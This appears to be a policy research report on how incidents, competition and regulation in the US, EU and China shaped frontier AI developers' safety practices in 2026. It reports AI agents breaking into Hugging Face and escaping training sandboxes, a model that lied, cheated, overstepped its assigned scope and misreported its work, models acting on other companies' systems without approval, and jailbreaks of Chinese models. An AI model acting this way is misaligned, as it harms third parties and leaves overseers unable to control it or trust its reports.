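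Other developers made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. They judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That retreat may have made it easier for the others to weaken their commitments, but stronger competition could also have led all four to do so independently.

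California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason not to publish promises they might break. This probably doesn't explain Anthropic's change, because the company handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. It might explain more at a company that uses one document for both legal compliance and its voluntary commitments.

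### What OpenAI held back in 2026

A few months later OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Its pauses affected Astra, its most capable line of models, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
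| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The same |
| August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its frontier models | An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot |
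| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had exceeded its instructions in tests |

The September pause is the clearest case of an incident changing a developer's practice. OpenAI had meant to keep the agent off the internet, and it stopped training when the agent got out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then sent teams of agents to look for other ways out, and that the agents found previously unknown software flaws. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company now trains its most capable models without internet access.

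The causes of the August slowdown are harder to separate, because the Hugging Face break-in and the findings about Astra came within weeks of each other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons. Astra took no part in the break-in, so its delay was probably due more to its test results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

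No regulator seems to have ordered the slowdown. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). S.B. 53 could still have influenced the decision, because it requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, which required stronger safeguards for a Critical model. But neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions the law. Pressure from staff may also have contributed.

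The pauses were expensive for OpenAI, which says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of the model activity it covers. But another break-in could have cost much more. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could sue or take their business elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the company was also preparing to list on the stock market. An uncontrolled cyberattack would probably put off investors more than a two-week delay.

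OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A company can charge for this kind of access, so a restricted release costs it less than a cancelled one.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done. These safety problems also make a bad product, because a business can't rely on an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had both ethical and commercial reasons to cancel the release.

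The cancellation also did OpenAI less commercial harm than it might have, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and two other GPT-6 models the previous week. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, but without a matching figure for GPT-6.1, we can't tell how much the extra weeks of work contributed.

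Sam Altman presented the August pause as a matter of principle, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work. He may be sincere, but a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits could have done the same. A pause that continued after it had stopped making commercial sense would be better evidence of conscience, but one of these pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days.

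OpenAI showed that a leading developer can stop some training alone and still keep its position, which counts against the claim that unilateral pauses are hopeless. But the pauses were short. The original pledges, which have since been weakened, could have required a stop of many months, until safeguards were ready, and OpenAI hasn't tried that. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries". On thezvi's reading, Anthropic similarly treats slowing down as something for the whole industry in its share filing.

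Anthropic at first resisted any slowdown, insisting days before OpenAI's August announcement that its own measures were solid enough, according to Axios. By the end of the month, it too had paused some of its riskier training environments. It had also disclosed incidents in which its models took unapproved actions on other companies' systems, so an incident is again the most likely trigger. OpenAI's example could have made the decision easier, since Anthropic no longer had to worry that its main rival was moving at full speed. The public evidence doesn't show how much either factor mattered.

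### The Pentagon contract

Self-interest explains Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon less well. The company gave up its contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. No law required it to refuse, and the government was pressing it to agree. The refusal also did not follow a failed test or a break-in, as OpenAI's pauses did.

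Anthropic evidently thinks the dispute could still hurt it, since its S-1 lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). But the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could afford to lose one customer.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company gave up its unconditional pause pledge partly because rivals would carry on if it paused. It could likewise expect a competitor to do the military work it refused. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military uses, and that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships.

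The difference is most likely due to the size of the stakes. Losing a contract does limited damage, while a developer that pauses indefinitely could lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic may also care more about what its own model does than about the total amount of military AI. Either way, it seems willing to accept some losses for its principles, up to a limit that depends on its commercial position.

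Anthropic's principles were also narrower than the dispute might suggest. Reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its refusal.

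### Technical lead as a rival explanation

Companies with better models encounter dangerous capabilities first. If OpenAI tests for cyberattacks more thoroughly than Mistral does, the reason could be that OpenAI's models are much better at carrying them out. The three highest-scoring developers in the index are all American or American-owned, but they are also among the most technically advanced, so an effect of technical lead could easily be mistaken for an effect of nationality.

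OpenAI's history supports this explanation, because its practices became stricter as its models improved, while the company stayed in the same country. It first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. In August it required its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools, and for GPT-6 Astra it extended this to all use with tools. It then added an alignment test that a model like Astra has to pass before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had criticised the company for completing outside tests after staff were already using a model widely.

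However, the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same period, so capability wasn't the only thing that changed. The evidence from Meta has the same problem. Meta tested Muse Spark more than its earlier models, but it had also moved away from open weights for its flagship, which gave it more control and more to protect.

A technical lead also affects how much a company loses by delaying a release. In the invented example, the company waited when its rivals were far behind and released when one was close. Anthropic's policy contains nearly the same rule, since it promises to delay unilaterally only while it has a significant lead. A lead can therefore make a company more careful both because its models are more dangerous and because it has more time. When rivals catch up, the company loses that extra time, but its models remain just as dangerous.

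Technical lead can't explain everything the leaders do. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, when its models were much weaker than any the institute graded in 2026. If capability alone determined safety practice, DeepSeek and Mistral should by now have done at least as much as Anthropic had then, but neither has published a safety framework or dangerous-capability tests.

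A company that is behind could reasonably skip some tests, because if a competitor's stronger model turns out to be harmless in some respect, a weaker one probably is too. This reasoning doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where the leaders' tests found serious danger, and a follower has to test its own model to know how far behind it is. Being behind is an even worse excuse for skipping tests if a developer releases open weights, since it can't correct a mistake after release.

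Technical lead probably explains much of why OpenAI restricted Astra so heavily, but much less of why other developers publish no tests. Separating the effect of technical lead from that of nationality would require a Chinese or European model as capable as Astra. If its developer ran similar tests and imposed similar restrictions, that would be good evidence that capability had produced much of the national gap. Such a comparison would be more useful than one based on the 2026 grades, because Chinese developers' practices are already changing.

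## What regulation has changed in the European Union and the United States

The EU and several American states now have laws written for the most capable AI models. To find out whether these laws have changed what developers do, we need to know which companies each law covers, what they must write, who reads it, and what the penalties are for a breach.

### Who has to comply

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These additional duties normally start at a threshold of 10^25 operations of training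 computation. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces them, can exempt a company whose model is above the threshold or add a model below it.

The Act describes the heavier duties only broadly, so the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company can refuse to sign the Code but must still follow the Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, explain that a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way and may get more requests for information.

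California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Its stricter duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS gives January 2027 as the law's starting date, but in January 2026 Kodama and Chen already described it as binding.

Outsiders can't always tell which companies exceed the training computation threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS found that only OpenAI and xAI did, while Kodama and Chen also name Anthropic and Google among the developers covered by California and EU law. Epoch has to estimate training computation from outside the companies, and SB 53 also counts models still in training.

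### What developers must write, and who reads it

Both systems centre on a safety framework, but they differ in most of the details.

| | AI Act with the Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to manage | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; serious crimes by an AI acting on its own; loss of control |
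| Main reader of the framework | The AI Office | The public |
| Outside testing | Compulsory for most new frontier models | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

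The row on readers matters most for anyone comparing companies from outside. A large developer in California must publish its framework on its website. Under the Code, a signatory sends its full framework to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore comply fully in Europe while publishing little for outside reviewers to examine.

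The Code is stricter about testing. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, and access to a version with minimal safeguards if one exists. Signatories can skip outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as an existing one, or if they can't find qualified experts.

The EU and California also define incidents differently. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the event counted under the Code as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. California's list has no general category for cyberattacks on other companies. The break-in would count there only if it amounted to a catastrophic risk coming true, or if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls outside a test designed to provoke deception.

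New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly resembles SB 53. It requires a more detailed framework and allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but CSIS notes that the act has no whistleblower protections. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation. That could fill an important gap, since no developer in the AI Safety Index had independent experts check its internal safety evaluations.

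### What a breach costs

A fine under SB 53 would hardly affect the largest developers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $489 million on that half-year alone. The American penalties can add up over several violations, and New York's rise to $3 million for repeat offences, but they are still small relative to that revenue.

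The Commission can fine companies, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. Losing the European market would cost most large developers far more than any fine California could impose.

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding, which gives the law some force beyond the size of the fine. A company that breaks its published promises risks being sued by the state and giving other plaintiffs embarrassing evidence. However, the company chooses what to promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

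### What changed as the deadlines approached

The five American-owned developers in the index published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the deadlines approached, while Mistral and the three Chinese companies published none. California's SB 53 fits this division better than the AI Act does, because it requires publication and probably covers all five American-owned developers and none of the other four. But all five had published some kind of framework before California enacted the law, so it can explain only the later versions.

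The content of those versions is better evidence that the law had an effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's updated framework added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The Code requires signatories to manage harmful manipulation, which isn't on California's list. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Meta added provisions on loss of control, which both the Code and California's rules cover. This overlap suggests that the new rules influenced the companies, though they could have made the changes for their own reasons, as their models were becoming more capable.

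Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the Code by 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The deadline almost certainly explains the timing. The document doesn't show that OpenAI changed how it tests its models, because a company can write one by matching its existing practices to the Code's headings.

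Signing the Code is a weak indicator of a company's safety practice. When the Commission first published the list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed all of it, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused, and none of the three Chinese developers was on the list. The five signatories average 1.59 in the index and the four others 0.89, but two of the five have failing grades. Meta scored about twice as high as xAI, even though xAI had signed the chapter that covers these practices.

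Another possible effect is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model only to selected organisations. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that the Code suggests staged access and vetted users for dangerous models, and that Anthropic signed it. The release was consistent with the Code, but the Code may not have caused it. Anthropic said it wanted to limit misuse and give defenders time to adapt, and its own policies had called for stronger safeguards on dangerous models since 2023. The Commission also couldn't yet have fined Anthropic.

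### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

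In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It didn't name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The second set is more useful evidence of whether enforcement matters. The duty to publish a training summary had existed for a year, although models already on the market had until August 2027. Few companies have a commercial reason to reveal what they trained on, so a summary that appears after a formal request would be fairly clear evidence that the law had an effect. Judging by the number of companies that hadn't published one, a duty without enforcement seems easy to ignore.

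If a provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A spokesman said in September that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them.

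In November the Commission was still requesting information from developers. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, which favours strict enforcement, also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

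OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August, before the Commission sent any requests, so the requests can't have caused it. OpenAI could have anticipated them, since the start date of the Commission's powers was already known, but the break-in and the results of the company's own tests are enough to explain the pause. The September pause came after the requests, but its immediate trigger was another incident.

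The open letter's other complaint is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that publishing more wouldn't fully solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and outsiders need expert help to interpret them. The paper proposes four levels of audit, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each level. Current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. For now, the AI Office can demand information that the public never sees, but it may struggle to check whether the information is true.

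### How a rule reaches companies elsewhere

A law can change a company's behavior outside the place that passed it. The political scientist David Vogel called one version of this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to abandon. Other states later adopted similar limits. Companies that already met the strict standard had less reason to oppose it elsewhere, and could gain if their rivals had to meet it too.

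The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied a similar idea to the EU and named it the "Brussels effect". She argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions of their products.

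Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. Developers usually test a model once for all markets, so a European duty to test would protect American users too. But they can easily release the model later in one region or label its outputs differently there. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models, for example, excluded people and companies based in the EU, but there is no sign that Meta tested the models differently for other users.

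Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one system card per model for the whole world, so comparing the same company inside and outside the EU would miss any effect of European law on those documents. Such a comparison mainly shows how the law affects product availability.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively expected that some companies would change their products worldwide and that some other governments would copy the law. They thought worldwide product changes were especially likely from large American companies whose systems the Act would class as "high-risk", such as those used in hiring. We can't test this prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027.

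CSIS doubts that American states copied the EU. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations before the EU had settled its own, and most state bills still use that figure. Many of the same people worked on AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047, then helped lead the drafting of the Code. These are good reasons to doubt that the EU was the sole origin of these rules, but weaker reasons to doubt that it affected companies, which could have changed their practices because of the AI Act whatever inspired SB 53.

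### The American export directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't American citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, according to CSIS. This abrupt action didn't rely on any AI safety law. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, but here the government applied them to the use of models on a company's own servers.

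AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that the order led Anthropic to take Mythos offline. The government lifted the ban in late June. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

This is an example of Bradford's last condition. The directive was about foreigners, but online services are much better at identifying a user's location than their citizenship. If a company can't reliably tell foreigners from citizens, the safest way to comply is to block everyone, so a rule about some users ends up affecting all of them.

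The directive also shows that American developers face more legal pressure than the number of US statutes suggests. The United States had no comprehensive AI law, yet its government got a leading model off the market within days. The European Commission has explicit powers to take a model off the market, but had publicly used only its power to ask questions. American companies had good reason to keep their government informed after June, and OpenAI did so voluntarily when it delayed Astra in August.

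But the directive only restricted who could use an existing model, and it lasted only a few weeks. It set no safety standard for developers to meet and no test that Anthropic could have passed in advance. An executive order the same month created a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also had agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release. These arrangements probably affect testing more than the directive did, although a company may find it harder to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just shut down a rival's model.

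### What Mistral's case proves

Mistral told AFP that it complies with the AI Act. That could be true even though it came last in the index, with no published safety framework and no dangerous-capability tests that the reviewers could find.

First, the heavier duties may not cover the model that the institute assessed. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the ones a model uses at any one time, and a token is a short piece of text. Mistral Large 3 has about 41 billion active parameters, so it would have reached the threshold of 10^25 operations after roughly 41 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Without Mistral's own figure, it is unclear whether Large 3 reached the threshold.

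An older model, Mistral Large 2, was probably above the EU AI Act's compute threshold, since Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. But Mistral released it in 2024, and the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce anything. Its grades therefore cover only how Mistral behaved while it had duties but faced no penalty for breaching them.

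Finally, Mistral might have sent a framework to the AI Office without publishing it. Outsiders can't check this, and assuming it would be generous to Mistral. As a signatory, Mistral promised to write a framework if it has a model with systemic risk, and publishing one would have been an easy way to improve its grade.

Mistral's case shows that having its headquarters under the strictest law doesn't make a company careful. The case is still compatible with the claim that regulation changes safety practice, since Anthropic has to follow both the AI Act and California's law.

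xAI is a harder case for the legal explanation. It sells in Europe, has signed the Code's safety chapter, and has trained models above even California's threshold, according to the estimates that CSIS used. It did publish a framework. Yet the institute found no meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Law may have helped to produce the document, but so far it hasn't produced much of what the document is for.

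On 6 October 2026 Mistral introduced Large 4, its most capable model, with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It would cross the EU's compute threshold if trained on about 34 trillion tokens, and California's only at an implausible 340 trillion. Mistral claims that the model leads open models on cybersecurity tasks, and cyber offence is one of the four risks in the Code. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported its release for download on 29 October, and Mistral can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If the AI Office thinks Large 4 poses a systemic risk, it can designate it as a systemic-risk model even if it falls below the EU threshold.

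The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also provides a new standard for judging what Mistral and others write. It explains that a framework must allocate four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. In July, the institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executive approval, though Google had signed the Code a year earlier. If several signatories clarify this soon after the Commission's guidance, regulation will be the most likely reason.

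### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Mistral also argued that the index penalises open-weight models. It told AFP that companies that download such a model decide how to adjust and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their situation requires. Mistral, Google and OpenAI all took a similar position in 2023, when they asked the EU to put duties on companies that build products from a model instead of on its developer.

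*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how that arrangement could go wrong. In the paper's model, a developer first makes a general-purpose system with a certain level of safety. A specialist, such as a company that makes medical software, can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

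In the simplest version, the final product earns revenue equal to its safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, their profits are:

developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's safety)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (final safety − developer's safety)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety. It stops there because another 0.01 would cost slightly more than the 0.005 it would bring in revenue. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

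Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a final product with safety of at least 0.49, a level the product already exceeded. The developer can now add no safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The developer gets half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost. The specialist still makes a profit, though only 0.0049, so it complies and stops at the legal minimum.

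| Minimum safety the law requires | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but a weaker rule can reduce safety further. With an equal split, any legal minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 gives the developer a reason to stop contributing, and safety drops to that minimum. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring it, and if it is above 0.50, safety rises.

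The companies might also renegotiate how they share revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' example, with a safety minimum of 0.49, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245 of safety. The specialist makes no profit, and final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

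Regulating both companies works much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. A promise alone couldn't have achieved this, because the specialist would have earned more by adding less safety once the developer had done its part. The law makes the promise credible, which gives a developer a commercial reason to want regulation, provided that it also applies to the developer's customers.

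Developers might also lobby for rules on others because, in the model, such rules can raise their own profit. In the table, a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone raises the developer's profit from 0.188 to 0.245, while a minimum of 0.50 for the developer alone cuts it to 0.125. These figures assume that customers pay for safety and that the law is fully enforced. Neither is certain for frontier AI. For example, customers pay nothing extra to prevent harm to strangers.

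A developer that releases its model with open weights may receive only a small share of what specialists earn. If its share is 10%, the rule backfires only between 0.475 and 0.50, so the danger is smaller, but the developer would have added just 0.05 of safety without the rule. Mistral is right that its customers can build their own controls, and in this model they would do nearly all of the safety work. That makes a direct duty on the developer more useful, especially for tests that a hospital or bank lacks the staff and money to run.

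The EU has so far avoided the arrangement that backfires, in which binding rules cover uses of AI but not the developers of the models. Its duties on developers are already in force, while most of its rules for high-risk uses come later. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed something closer to that arrangement, with binding rules for uses of AI and only codes of conduct for model developers.

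## China's rules and what its developers publish about safety

China already has an arrangement similar to the one France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. Its binding rules cover AI services, while its rules for the underlying models are mostly voluntary. The parallel isn't exact, because a company like DeepSeek both makes a model and runs a chatbot on it, so the service rules also apply to the developer. But they apply to it as a chatbot operator, and they cover what a regulator would want to know about a chatbot.

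### What a company must do before and after launch

A company must file a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed this filing and another 435 apps or functions had registered, according to *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (陈, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu about why China has so little public argument over AI risk. Filing isn't formally a licence, but it identifies who is responsible for a service, acts as a check before launch and gives officials a starting point for later supervision.

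A national standard sets requirements for a company's training data, the quality of its data labelling, the source of the underlying model, the content of answers, transparency towards users and complaint handling. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The translators note that it adds procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. They doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

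The Cyberspace Administration of China has also questioned models directly, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025). Officials asked about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping to check whether the models "embody core socialist values".

Once a service is running, labelling rules in force since 2025 require its generated text, images, audio and video to carry a label that people can see and a hidden one that software can read. Platforms that distribute the content also have to check for labels, and users have to declare what they generated.

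The newest binding rules cover services that imitate human companionship, such as companion chatbots. Five government departments issued them in April 2026, and they took effect in July. Providers must remind users that they are talking to a machine, guard against addiction, assess the safety of the service and file its algorithm. The rules target emotional dependence, manipulation and harm to minors.

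Some of these duties go further than anything in American federal law, but none requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Indian Express, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to conduct or publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

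According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), the rules have mostly affected public online services inside China, while companies treated weights published on international platforms as research tools. A model that goes through filing and labelling as a chatbot in China can therefore face very little scrutiny when it is downloaded abroad.

Content controls don't automatically protect against other kinds of misuse. When Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to meet the official standard, their version blocked nearly 100% of 14 common threats but only a little over 40% of jailbreaks, according to Jackson. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how testers at the China Media Project got instructions for anthrax and explosives out of R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.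 The testers made only a handful of attempts, all in English, and did not do a systematic comparison. Still, the trick worked on both models, which suggests that heavy regulation doesn't necessarily make a model hard to misuse.

### The voluntary layer

Chinese policy addresses severe risks mainly in non-binding documents. Seventeen Chinese companies signed joint safety commitments in December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed in a commentary the following month. The commitments don't seem to have made publishing safety information routine. A year after the signing, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. The company may have run tests without publishing them.

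The government's main statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the standards committee TC260 writes it, and that the Cyberspace Administration uses the committee's yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. Version 3.0, released in September 2026, lists risks including models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide abilities and get around safety controls. SemiAnalysis reads the framework as attaching no mandatory duties to any level of capability.

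Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, says that version 3.0 "explicitly adds" the risk of losing control of AI. The detail may be new, but earlier versions also covered the risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control, and about abuse of open-source models, in version 2.0 a year earlier. A summary of version 1.0 by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists loss of control too. Chinese developers had therefore had at least a year of official warnings before they began to change their practices.

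The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. In mid-2025 it didn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself.

### How often Chinese developers publish test results

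SemiAnalysis has done the largest review of what Chinese developers disclose. It covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

| Result | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of those, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
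| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

A disclosure counted only if the company published a specific result for a named model. A general statement that it had trained or tested the model for safety wasn't enough. The result could be about toxicity, privacy or refusals as well as dangerous capabilities, so the 31 include tests that don't cover weapons or cyberattacks. The 13 releases in neither the first group nor the last presumably had disclosures that didn't meet this definition.

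The 3.6% figure makes the companies' record look worse than it is because it counts every release equally. If all nine companies had published full results for one flagship a year for six years, those 54 releases would still be only 6.3% of the total. The nine results available by launch are more worrying because they average one per company in almost six years. SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

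The researchers couldn't see private tests, so some of the 813 releases without a disclosure may have been tested privately. They also gave no comparable figure for American developers. The leading American companies release minor models too, and most of the American products in the AI Agent Index had no published safety results. The count is good evidence that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, but it doesn't show how much more rarely they publish them than American companies do.

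Thorbecke repeats the 3.6% figure as the share of releases "accompanied by a published safety report". This overstates the share, because 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

SemiAnalysis stopped counting just before several of these companies changed their behaviour.

| 2026 | What Chinese developers did | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| July | | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face; British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 would help with cyberattacks |
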